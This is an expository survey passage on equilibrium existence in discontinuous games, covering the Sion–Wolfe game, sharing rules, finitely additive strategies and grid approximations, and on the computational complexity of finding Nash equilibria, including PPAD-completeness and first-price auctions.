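One can also find an equilibrium of this example directly, in which each bidder with value v bids (v + 1)/2. A bidder with a value of 2 bids 1.50, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. Bidding 1.25 would win a quarter of the time and earn 0.75 × 1/4, or about 0.19, on average. Bidding 1.75 would win three quarters of the time and earn the same average payoff. Ties have probability zero, and each bidder's expected payoff before learning their value is 1/3.

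Existence theorems for general games with private information also limit how closely the players' information can be linked. The usual assumption, which Milgrom and Weber introduced in 1985, rules out, for example, two players observing exactly the same signal from a continuous range. Reny notes that without this assumption an equilibrium may not exist, even if each player has only finitely many actions. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean used the assumption in 2018 to extend uniform payoff security to games with private information.

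These theorems also assume a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs all come from one shared probability distribution. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2026) drops this assumption and still covers games with discontinuous payoffs. It requires instead that there be a single distribution that makes the players' private information independent and gives positive probability to every event any player thinks possible. Any game with countably many possible pieces of private information meets this requirement, however much the players' beliefs differ.

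### Where the Sion–Wolfe game fails

The Sion–Wolfe game has compact strategy sets, bounded payoffs that always add up to zero, and jumps only on the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2. It is payoff secure in pure strategies, but Carmona showed that its mixed extension is not. The mixed extension is quasiconcave, as every mixed extension is, and it is reciprocally upper semicontinuous because expected payoffs add up to zero. If it were also payoff secure, the game would have a mixed equilibrium, which Sion and Wolfe had ruled out.

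Security also fails at the following profile. Player 1 chooses 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and player 2 chooses 1. Both possible outcomes are ties, so both players get 0. Now suppose player 1 replaces 1/2 with 0.49. If player 2 still chooses 1, player 1 wins 1 when playing 0.49 and ties when playing 1, for an expected payoff of 1/3. If player 2 switches to 0.75, player 1 loses 1 when playing 0.49 and wins 1 when playing 1, which again gives 1/3. No other choice gives player 2 a higher payoff. The same holds if player 1 uses any other number just below 1/2, so player 2 cannot secure more than −1/3 at this profile, even though they get 0 there.

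Player 2 can escape either tie against a pure strategy. If player 1 chooses 1/2, player 2 can switch to 0.75. If player 1 chooses 1, player 2 can stay at 1 and do at least as well after any small change. Against the mixture, player 2 has to reply to both possibilities at once, and the reply that works against one does badly against the other.

The game fails uniform payoff security at the same point. Player 2's choice of 1 beats every number strictly between 1/2 and 1 and ties with 1/2. Any replacement below 1 loses to the numbers between it and 1, and 1 loses to the numbers just below 1/2. Weak lower semicontinuity fails there too. Player 2 can only move down from 1, and if player 1 chooses 1, any such move turns a tie into a loss.

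## Restoring existence by changing the game or the strategies

The Sion–Wolfe game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Economists have restored existence by changing the payoffs at the jumps, enlarging the set of mixed strategies, or replacing the interval of pure strategies with a finite grid. Player 1's equilibrium payoff can then be anything from 1/3 to 1/2, depending on the details of the change.

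### Choosing the tie rule as part of the solution

In many models the equal split at a tie is the economist's convention rather than a fact about the market. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, proposed solving for the split together with the strategies. A sharing rule q assigns to every profile x a weighted average of payoff vectors that the original game gives at x or approaches along some sequence of profiles converging to x. Where payoffs are continuous, these vectors are all the same, so q can differ from the original payoffs only at the jumps. A solution consists of a sharing rule q and a mixed Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs q. Simon and Zame proved that a solution always exists if strategy sets are compact, payoffs are bounded, and some technical conditions hold.

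In the location game, seller 1's share approaches 0.8 as the sellers get closer, but is 0.5 when they meet. A sharing rule may therefore give seller 1 any share from 0.5 to 0.8 at the meeting point. Only a share of 0.8 removes seller 1's incentive to stop just short of that point, and it makes both sellers locating at 0.8 an equilibrium. In Simon and Zame's original version, two psychologists choose offices along a highway, one in California and the other in Oregon. If both locate at the state line, the new rule gives each the clients on their own side.

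The rule that awards ties to the low-cost firm in price competition is also a sharing rule. In both games, the solution matches what happens in close approximate equilibria. Bich and Laraki proved that, in general, the limit of any sequence of ever closer approximate equilibria, together with the limiting payoffs, is an equilibrium under some sharing rule.

The converse is false, because the Sion–Wolfe game has sharing-rule solutions but no close approximate equilibria. Suppose player 2 wins every tie at the second battlefield. Player 1 can then guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/3 by choosing 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. These strategies form an equilibrium of the modified game, which has value 1/3.

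If player 1 wins those ties instead, the value is 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by choosing 0 and 1/2 with probability 1/4 each and 1 with probability 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by choosing 0.4 and 0.8 with probability 1/4 each and 1 with probability 1/2. Both tie-breaking rules meet Simon and Zame's conditions, and their theorem provides no basis for choosing between them.

### When a sharing rule changes too much

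Some jumps in payoffs do not come from ties that need a tie-breaking rule. *Nash equilibrium and generalized integration for infinite normal form games* (Stinchcombe, 2005) describes a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 earns 2 for picking 0 and otherwise earns the number picked. Player 2 earns their own number if player 1 picks a positive one, and 2 minus their own number if player 1 picks 0. Player 1 does best by picking 0 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 does best by picking 0 too, and both earn 2.

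But when player 1 picks a tiny positive number, player 1 earns almost nothing and player 2 earns their own number. A sharing rule may extend these payoffs to 0 itself, which removes player 1's reward for picking 0. Each player then earns exactly the number they pick, so both pick 1 and earn 1. In the original game, picking 1 is strictly dominated for player 1 by picking 0, which guarantees 2.

*A Unified Approach to Equilibrium Existence in Discontinuous Strategic Games* (Bich and Laraki, 2012) shows that the same thing can happen with a single player. Suppose the player earns 1 for picking 1 and nothing for any lower number. A sharing rule may set the payoff at 1 to 0, after which every choice is a solution. To prevent this, Bich and Laraki propose that any deviation from the solution must earn at least what it would secure in the original game, where the other players might shift slightly.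 Player 1 in Stinchcombe's game secures 2 by picking 0, so this requirement rules out both players picking 1. In later work, Bich and Laraki proved that every game covered by Simon and Zame's theorem has a solution in which no player earns less than they could secure in the original game.

The floor still permits some odd solutions, as in a game that Khan and colleagues adapted from one by Stinchcombe. Player 2 earns 2 for picking 0 and otherwise earns the number they pick, so player 2 should pick 0. Player 1 also earns the number they pick if it is positive. If player 1 picks 0, they earn 2 when player 2 also picks 0, and nothing otherwise. The sensible outcome is that both pick 0 and earn 2. But player 1 would lose the 2 if player 2 moved away from 0 at all, so player 1 cannot secure it, and a sharing rule may lower player 1's payoff at that outcome to 0. Player 1 then picks 1 and earns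 1, while player 2 still picks 0.

A sharing rule can also introduce what Stinchcombe calls spurious correlation. Suppose two players each pick a number from −1 to 1. They earn 2 and 1 if both numbers are positive, 1 and 2 if both are negative, and nothing otherwise. Because a sharing rule may average nearby payoffs, it can give each player 1.5 when both pick 0. Independent players could never average 1.5 each by picking numbers near 0, because they would need to be on the same side every time and on each side half the time, which takes a shared coin toss. Correlated equilibrium, by contrast, makes such a shared signal an explicit part of the solution.

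Khan and colleagues object most strongly to changing the tie rule in auctions, where it is one of the published rules of the sale. An equilibrium under another rule may be uninformative about how people bid in the actual auction. They acknowledge, though, that the tie rule does not matter for a large class of auctions. When bidders' private values are spread smoothly enough, ties are irrelevant in equilibrium, so an equilibrium found with a convenient tie rule is also one under the actual rule.

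Private information makes a suitable tie rule harder to find. Giving the object to the tied bidder who values it most requires knowing the bidders' values, and in some games no tie rule leads to an equilibrium. *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (Jackson, Simon, Swinkels and Zame, 2002) shows that existence returns if players can also send costless messages about what they know, under a rule that gives them no reason to lie. Bich and Laraki illustrate this with a first-price auction in which tied bidders enter a second auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is optimal in the second auction, so the object goes to the tied bidder who values it most.

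### Choosing "just below" a number

Khan and colleagues keep the payoffs unchanged and widen the set of mixed strategies, so that a player can choose a number just below 1/2. For every ε > 0, such a strategy gives probability 1 to the interval from 1/2 − ε up to but not including 1/2, yet it gives probability 0 to every single number.

No ordinary probability distribution can describe a player who is certain to choose a number below 1/2 but closer to it than any fixed distance. Ordinary distributions are countably additive, which means that if a set is divided into an endless list of separate pieces, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the whole. The numbers from 0 up to but not including 1/2 can be divided into the pieces from 0 to 1/4, from 1/4 to 3/8, from 3/8 to 7/16 and so on. The player is certain to choose a number beyond each piece, so each piece has probability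 0, yet together they have probability 1. Khan and colleagues require probabilities to add up only for finitely many pieces, which is called finite additivity.

With this change, the location game has an equilibrium without a new tie rule. Seller 1 stands just below 0.8 and gets a share of 0.8, seller 2 stands at 0.8, and neither can do better by moving to a definite position.

Khan and colleagues proved three main theorems about such strategies:

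- **Theorem A.** Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies. The strategy sets can be anything, and there can even be infinitely many players.
- **Theorem B.** The set of these equilibria is compact. If the payoffs of a sequence of games converge uniformly, any limit of the games' equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game.
- **Theorem C.** Existence and the properties in Theorem B also hold for the equilibria that are limits of equilibria of finite versions of the game. They hold too if one first repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies from the finite versions, and the resulting limits put no probability on strategies that such deletion removes from the original game.

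The proof starts from finite versions of the game, which have equilibria by Nash's theorem, and keeps adding strategies so that each strategy of the original game is eventually included and never removed. Finitely additive probabilities form a compact set even if convergence means that the probability of every set converges, so the finite equilibria have a limit point. Under this notion of convergence, expected payoffs also converge, even when payoffs are discontinuous. Any given deviation is eventually available in the finite versions, where it does not raise the player's expected payoff, so it does not raise it in the limit either.

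Ordinary distributions lack this kind of compactness. If a player chooses 0.49, then 0.499, then 0.4999 and so on, the probability of being below 1/2 is always 1, but no ordinary distribution is the limit in this sense. Glicksberg's approach takes choosing 1/2 with certainty as the limit, which is harmless if payoffs are continuous. For games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, finitely additive equilibria therefore yield the same payoffs as ordinary ones.

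The wider set of strategies can also allow a better outcome in a game that already has an ordinary equilibrium. In an example from Khan and colleagues, player 1 picks a number x from 0 to 1 and one of two projects, and player 2 picks a number y from 0 to 1. Both players always get the same payoff. The first project pays (2 − x)(2 − y). The second pays 1.5(x + 1)(y + 1) if both numbers are below 1, and nothing otherwise. In the only ordinary equilibrium, player 1 picks the first project, both numbers are 0 and each player earns 4. In the wider set, both players can choose "just below 1", and each earns 6 if player 1 picks the second project. Ordinary strategies can come close to this outcome. If both numbers are 0.99 and player 1 picks the second project, each player earns about 5.94 and could gain at most about 0.03 by deviating.

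### When the order of averaging matters

A well-known difficulty with finitely additive strategies is that the expected payoff can depend on which player's choice is averaged over first. In Wald's game, the player who names the larger whole number wins. Suppose each player's strategy gives probability 0 to every finite set of numbers. Whatever number player 2 names, player 1's number is larger with probability 1, so averaging over player 1's choice first gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1. Player 2's number is likewise larger with probability 1 than any number player 1 names, so averaging over player 2's choice first gives player 1 an expected payoff of −1.

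For ordinary distributions and bounded payoffs, Fubini's theorem guarantees that the order of integration does not matter. In 1950 Samuel Karlin published a general existence theorem for zero-sum games with finitely additive strategies that relied on the order not mattering, without stating this assumption. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample, a zero-sum game in which each player gets −1 if each calculates their own payoff in the order that treats their own choice as fixed. Payoffs in a zero-sum game must add up to 0, so these cannot both be correct.

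Some later definitions avoided the problem by averaging optimistically for the equilibrium and pessimistically for deviations. Suppose two sellers with no costs face 100 customers who will each pay up to 10. Under these definitions, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to charge just below 10. Each seller's payoff is counted as 1,000, as if that seller were always the cheaper one, although the two together can earn at most 1,000. A seller who switched to 9.90 would earn 990, so the switch looks like a loss.

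Khan and colleagues instead define an equilibrium as a single joint probability over profiles and use it to calculate every player's payoff. The players' choices must be independent, so the probability that player 1's choice is in one set and player 2's is in another must equal the product of the two separate probabilities. In the price game, the two sellers' payoffs then add up to at most 1,000, so at least one seller earns at most 500. That seller would gain by charging 9.90, so the supposed equilibrium no longer counts as one.

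Independence does not always determine the joint probability. In Wald's game, it does not fix the probability that player 1's number is larger, so any payoff from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff. The limits in Theorem C allow only three of these payoffs: 1 if player 1's finite list of numbers reaches further than player 2's, 0 if the lists reach equally far, and −1 if player 1's list reaches less far.

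Khan and colleagues conclude that the order of averaging is not a problem for these limits. They are right about calculating payoffs, since each finite game has definite payoffs and the limit inherits them. But in Wald's game the winner depends on the finite lists, which the original rules don't specify. The definition of equilibrium also considers only deviations to a definite strategy. A player who always loses cannot gain by naming any particular number, but would gain if their list reached further than the opponent's. Khan and colleagues argue that this restriction is justified because a finitely additive deviation has no definite payoff until one specifies how to approach it as a limit.

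### Grids for the Sion–Wolfe game

*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, by Aspect and Ewerhart, shows how much the choice of finite version can matter. For example, if both players must choose multiples of 1/10, each player uses only three numbers in the equilibrium. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| | y = 0.4 | y = 0.5 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **x = 0.4** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
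| **x = 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each player uses their three numbers with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, in the order shown. Every row and column then averages 2/5, and neither player can do better with any other multiple of 1/10. The same strategies give a value of 2/5 for any even number of steps from 4 upwards, with 0.4 replaced by the last grid point below 1/2.

Although the value stays at 2/5 as the grid becomes finer, the strategies do not converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The last grid point below 1/2 approaches 1/2, so in the usual sense player 1's limiting strategy is to play 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Player 2's is to play 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. Player 1 could get 3/5 against player 2's limiting strategy by always choosing 0, and player 2 could hold player 1's limiting strategy to 1/5 by always choosing 1.

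If the number of steps is odd, no two grid points differ by exactly 1/2, so there are no ties at the second battlefield. With steps of 1/9, differences of 4/9 and 5/9 lie on either side of the old tie line. One can keep the original payoffs or restore the ties in several ways, all of which approach the original payoffs as the grid becomes finer. The value depends on the choice, but not on the number of steps as long as it is at least 5:

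| Steps | Ties at the second battlefield (with 9 steps) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Original rule | 2/5 |
| Odd | None, as under the original rule | 3/7 |
| Odd | When y − x is 4/9 or 5/9 | 2/5 |
| Odd | When y − x is 5/9, which favours player 2 | 1/3 |
| Odd | When y − x is 4/9, which favours player 1 | 1/2 |

The lower and upper values of the original game are 1/3 and 3/7, so 1/2 is above both. The value reaches 1/2 only when the tie rule effectively reduces player 2's head start from 1/2 to 4/9. On finer grids the head start is closer to 1/2, but the value is still 1/2 because the head start is still smaller than 1/2. With the original payoffs, player 1 can guarantee 1/3 on any grid by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 2 can still hold player 1 to 3/7 on an even grid with at least 4 steps, and the value is exactly 3/7 on an odd grid.

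The finitely additive equilibria of the Sion–Wolfe game depend on the grid in the same way. Khan and colleagues find that player 1's payoff is 2/5 if both players have the same finite sets, and 1/3 if player 2's set contains a number closer to 1/2 from below than any in player 1's. If player 1's set contains the closer number instead, a similar calculation gives 3/7.

### What a grid settles

Restricting strategies to a finite grid always gives a game with an equilibrium, and in some games the details of the grid hardly matter. For example, when firms with unequal costs compete on price in whole cents, the low-cost firm charges one cent less than its rival's cost. Bich and Laraki show that as the smallest unit of money shrinks, the payoffs approach those under the sharing rule that favours the low-cost firm. The grid, the sharing rule and the approximate equilibria all lead to the same prediction.

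Even a fine grid can give misleading results if it omits a particular strategy. In Stinchcombe's game, both players pick 0 if the grid includes 0, but they pick 1 if it contains 1 and omits 0, however fine it is. Khan and colleagues therefore require that each strategy eventually appear in the finite versions, not just that the grid come close to every strategy.

The Sion–Wolfe game is harder because several sensible grids include all the special numbers but give different values. Khan and colleagues infer that an infinite game is incomplete until one says which large finite sets it represents, so a zero-sum game may reasonably have more than one value. Aspect and Ewerhart argue that solving a modified version does not solve the original game, and urge caution in using grids to predict play.

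In a real contest, the situation determines the grid. Suppose each commander has 1,000 battalions to divide between the battlefields, and player 2 has another 500 stationed at the second. The value is then 2/5. With 1,001 battalions each, a head start of exactly half is impossible, and the value is 1/2 if player 2 has 500 stationed battalions and 1/3 if player 2 has 501. Someone who knows the exact numbers can solve the game, but knowing only that the armies are large and the head start is about half is not enough to tell which value applies.

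## How hard it is to compute a Nash equilibrium

The Sion–Wolfe game has no equilibrium when the armies are infinitely divisible. If each commander has 1,000 battalions instead, the game is finite, and a standard algorithm finds an equilibrium quickly. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but for some, including some with only two players, no known algorithm finds one in a reasonable time. Jumps in payoffs do not cause this difficulty, so a better tie rule or a finer grid would not remove it.

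### Which games are easy

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is the table of payoffs. If the number of steps grows with the cube of the table's size, for example, doubling the table multiplies the steps by eight. With an exponential algorithm, adding a single strategy can double the number of steps.

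Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are easy to compute. In the battalion game, player 1 assigns a probability to each of 1,001 possible allocations, choosing the probabilities to maximize a number v, subject to earning at least v on average against each of player 2's allocations. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to solve such programs in polynomial time. Player 2 solves a matching program. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden 2018) explains that the two programs have the same value and that their solutions together form a Nash equilibrium.

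This works because each player in a zero-sum game can find their best guarantee without knowing what the opponent will do. In other games, the two mixtures have to be best replies to each other. If we knew which strategies each player uses with positive probability, we could find the exact probabilities with linear programs, but there may be too many possibilities to try. There are about a million pairs of strategy sets when each player has 10 strategies, and about 10³⁰ when each has 50. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of the 1960s avoids this search by following a path that always leads to an equilibrium of a two-player game, but the path can be exponentially long.

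### Guaranteed solutions that are hard to find

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. One NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

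Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably not NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists, while a formula may have no solution. Roughgarden retells a proof by Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou that makes this precise. Suppose we could quickly turn any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a solution of the formula or the answer "none". If a formula had no solution, the equilibrium would be a short, quickly checkable proof of that. Most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist.

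Papadimitriou therefore defined a smaller class, PPAD, around a problem called End of the Line. The problem involves a huge set of points, each labeled with a string of n zeros and ones. Given any point, one short program returns the next point and another returns the previous one, and either may return "none". An arrow runs from v to w if the first program returns w for v and the second returns v for w. Each point has at most one arrow in and one out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. We know one point where a path starts, and the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends.

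If we follow the arrows from the starting point, the path must stop, because the number of points is finite and we can never return to a point we have visited, which would need an extra arrow in. This argument does not tell us where the path stops. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ points, and visiting them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. An algorithm that can only run the two programs and read their answers must, in the worst case, look at a fixed fraction of all the points.

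An algorithm that analysed the programs' code might find a shortcut. Nobody has found one that works in general or proved that none exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. An efficient algorithm for PPAD would disprove several assumptions used in cryptography, which is some further evidence that PPAD is hard.

### From games to paths and back

PPAD consists of the problems that one can quickly translate into End of the Line. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is one of them, and a symmetric game with three strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors, helps show why. If both players use the same mixture, the possible mixtures form a triangle with a pure strategy at each corner. Nash's second proof uses a continuous rule that shifts weight towards better strategies and leaves only equilibria unchanged.

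We cut the triangle into tiny triangles and assign the colours red, green and blue to the three strategies. Each corner of a tiny triangle gets the colour of a strategy whose probability the rule lowers there. If the rule lowers none, that corner is an equilibrium. In a tiny triangle with all three colours, each probability falls at some corner. Because the rule is continuous, no probability can rise much anywhere in that triangle, and because the probabilities add up to 1, none can fall much either. Its points are therefore approximate equilibria.

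We can find such a triangle by treating every side with one red end and one green end as a door. A tiny triangle with all three colours has one door, and any other has two or none. The outer boundary has an odd number of doors, all on the side between the red and green corners, because the colour has to switch an odd number of times along that side. A walk enters through one of these doors and continues through doors for as long as it can. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outer doors, so at least one walk must end in a triangle with all three colours. Emanuel Sperner proved this in 1928, and the walk is an instance of End of the Line. The same argument works in higher dimensions, which are needed for larger games.

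Proving that finding an equilibrium is hard requires translating in the other direction, from paths to games. Roughgarden describes a simple game that encodes a different problem, which is to find a point that a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself leaves unchanged. Alice picks x and Bob picks y, both from 0 to 1. Alice earns 1 − (x − y)², so she wants to match Bob. Bob earns 1 − (y − f(x))², so he wants to match f(x). In equilibrium x = y = f(x), so finding an equilibrium also solves the problem.

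In three or more dimensions, f can be designed to push points along the arrows of an End of the Line problem, so that it leaves points almost unchanged only near the ends of paths. But a payoff table with a row for every point would be as large as the path. The hardness proofs keep the table small by storing numbers in the probabilities of the players' mixed strategies. The payoffs make these probabilities reproduce the calculations of the two programs in any equilibrium.

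Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, for games with four or more players. Others soon extended the result to three players. Some researchers still hoped that two-player games would be easier, because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too.

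### How much approximation helps

These results matter more because an approximate equilibrium can also be hard to find. Chen and colleagues proved that when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, finding an ε-equilibrium of a game with n strategies per player is still PPAD-complete when ε is 1/nᶜ, for any fixed c > 0.

With three or more players, an exact equilibrium is probably even harder to find. Its probabilities can be irrational, as in Nash's poker game. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class called FIXP for such problems and showed that finding an exact equilibrium is among the hardest of them. Finding rational probabilities close to an exact equilibrium is still hard, because an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact one. If a player earns 1 from A and 0.999 from B, always choosing B is a 0.001-equilibrium, but the only exact equilibrium is always to choose A.

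The problem is easier if we allow a fixed error. A 1/2-equilibrium of a two-player game takes only a few steps to find. We pick any row, find the column player's best reply to it, and then find the row player's best reply to that column. The row player then plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2, and the column player always plays that column. Each player is playing a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by deviating.

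For smaller errors, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta used a sampling argument. They start from an exact equilibrium, which must exist even if nobody knows it, and draw k strategies at random from each player's mixture. Each player then chooses among their k drawn strategies with equal probability. If k is large enough, every pure strategy is likely to earn within ε/2 of what it earned against the opponent's original mixture. The drawn strategies were all best replies, so they now earn at most ε/2 less, and any alternative earns at most ε/2 more. No player can then gain more than ε by switching, so the new mixtures form an ε-equilibrium.

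A standard bound on sampling error shows that slightly more than 2 ln(4n)/ε² draws per player are enough for this to happen with positive probability, so at least one sample of that size must work. With ε = 0.1, each player needs 1,659 draws if they have 1,000 strategies, and 3,041 if they have a million. The algorithm tries every possible sample and checks whether it is an ε-equilibrium. Its running time is n raised to a power proportional to (log n)/ε², which is called quasi-polynomial because it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm would be far too slow to use for ε = 0.1, but it shows that approximation with a fixed error is unlikely to be as hard as End of the Line.

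Aviad Rubinstein later proved that no algorithm can do much better when ε is a small enough constant, assuming that no algorithm for End of the Line is substantially faster than walking along the whole path. His proof turns an End of the Line problem with n-digit names into a game with roughly N = 2^√n strategies per player. A quasi-polynomial algorithm that takes N^(log N) steps then needs about 2ⁿ steps, as many as walking along the whole path. A substantially faster algorithm for games would therefore give a substantially faster one for End of the Line. Rubinstein's assumption is stronger than the assumption that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and Roughgarden calls its plausibility "far from clear".

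### Asking for a particular equilibrium

Finding one equilibrium is often not enough, because different equilibria make different predictions. In an example from Roughgarden, Alice and Bob each choose an Italian or a Thai restaurant. They earn nothing if they eat apart. If they eat together, Alice earns 2 at the Italian restaurant and 1 at the Thai one, and Bob earns the reverse. Both choosing Italian is one equilibrium, and both choosing Thai is another. In a third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they eat apart more than half the time and each earns 2/3 on average.

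The argument against NP-completeness does not apply to the question of whether a game has an equilibrium in which Alice earns at least 1.5, because the answer can be no. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that several questions of this kind are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves such results with a single construction, which also shows that counting a game's equilibria is hard. The paper's results hold even for symmetric two-player games.

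Some methods find an equilibrium by starting from a game that is easy to solve and gradually changing its payoffs into those of the target game, following the equilibrium as it moves. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) discusses proofs that finding the particular equilibrium such a method reaches is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder than finding just any equilibrium.

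### First-price auctions

Among games with payoff jumps, first-price auctions have received the most attention from computer scientists. The main models restrict bids to a finite list, so every bidder has a best reply. In *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021), Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues draw each bidder's value from a continuous distribution. An earlier theorem by Susan Athey guarantees a pure equilibrium in which bids never fall as values rise, so each strategy can be described by a few threshold values at which the bidder moves up to the next bid.

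Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of this auction is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete. Their proof requires many bidders and subjective beliefs, meaning that two bidders may disagree about the distribution of a third bidder's value. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of bidders and bids when the distributions are piecewise polynomial. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, removed the need for disagreement, but their proof requires an elaborate tie-breaking rule instead of a fair draw.

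If values also come from a finite list, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two bidders each value an object at 0 or 1 with equal probability and must bid multiples of 0.1. A bidder bids 0 when their value is 0, and the rival bids c when the rival's value is 1. If c is at most 0.4, the best reply for a bidder with value 1 is c + 0.1, which always wins. If c is 0.5 or more, the best reply is 0.1, which wins only when the rival's value is 0 but earns 0.45 on average. Best replies climb from 0.1 to 0.5 and then start again at 0.1, much as in the all-pay auction.

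*On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that deciding whether a discrete first-price auction has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even allowing a small error. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Both results again use subjective beliefs. In the NP-completeness proof, groups of bidders imitate the parts of a logical formula, which requires each bidder to respond to only one or two others. Subjective beliefs make this simple, because a bidder can be certain that all the remaining bidders have value 0.

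In *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025), Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when the bidders' values are drawn from one joint distribution. In that setting, one bidder's value can carry information about another's. The result doesn't depend on subjective beliefs or unusual tie rules. The proof arranges the bidders in layers and makes some combinations of values much rarer than others, so each bidder's best reply depends almost entirely on the common combinations.

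*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) settled the case in which all values come independently from the same continuous distribution, with an efficient algorithm. The main idea is to guess the payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value. Suppose two bidders have values spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and may bid only 0 or 0.25. Each bids 0.25 if their value is above a threshold s. A bid of 0.25 then wins with probability (1 + s)/2, counting a tie as half a win, so it gives a bidder with value 1 an expected payoff of 0.75(1 + s)/2.

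Each guess about this payoff determines s, and the guess is correct if a bidder at the threshold is indifferent between the two bids. A guess of 0.54 gives s = 0.44, where bidding 0.25 earns about 0.14 and bidding 0 earns about 0.10, so the guess is too high. A guess of 0.48 gives s = 0.28, where bidding 0 is better, so the guess is too low. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range between guesses and converges to 0.5, which gives s = 1/3. With more possible bids, it computes the thresholds one at a time, starting with the highest.

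If bidders may bid any amount, economists' formulas describe the equilibrium, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed how to compute it exactly when the distribution consists of polynomial pieces. But if the algorithm can only query the distribution's value at one point at a time, continuous bids are harder to handle than a finite list of bids. The number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, because the formula averages over all lower values. With a finite list, it grows only with a power of log(1/ε), because the algorithm needs to locate only the thresholds.

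Symmetric auctions have the same jumps at ties as the hard ones, so the jumps alone do not make an auction hard. The main remaining question is how hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium when bidders have independent values from different distributions, beliefs are shared, and ties are broken fairly. This problem is in PPAD, but nobody has shown whether it is PPAD-complete or easy.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

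In an auction with finitely many possible values and bids, one could in principle check whether each pure strategy profile is an equilibrium, however long that took. For infinite games in general, no algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists. Given any computer program, we can build a game in which a single player picks a number x from 0 to 1. Picking 1 earns nothing. For any smaller x, the program runs for 1/(1 − x) steps, rounded down, and the player earns 2 if it has stopped by then and x if it has not. If the program never stops, the player can always earn more by picking an x closer to 1, so the game has an equilibrium only if the program eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

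If the program stops, the player can earn 2 by picking a number close enough to 1, and any such choice is an equilibrium. If it runs forever, every number below 1 is worse than a slightly larger one, so there is no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. An algorithm that could decide whether such games have an equilibrium could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The example depends on the jumps in the payoffs. The strategy set is compact and the payoffs are bounded, so Glicksberg's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium if the payoffs were also continuous.

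The payoffs in most economic models are much simpler. In the price and location games, a few polynomial formulas and inequalities define them, so Alfred Tarski's general procedure for deciding statements about real numbers can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. The procedure does not directly apply to mixed strategies, since a distribution over an interval may take infinitely many numbers to describe. A similar difference between pure and mixed equilibria appears in games that go on forever. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies games in which players move simultaneously and care about their long-run average payoff. An algorithm can decide whether such a game has a pure equilibrium, but no algorithm can decide whether it has a randomised one.

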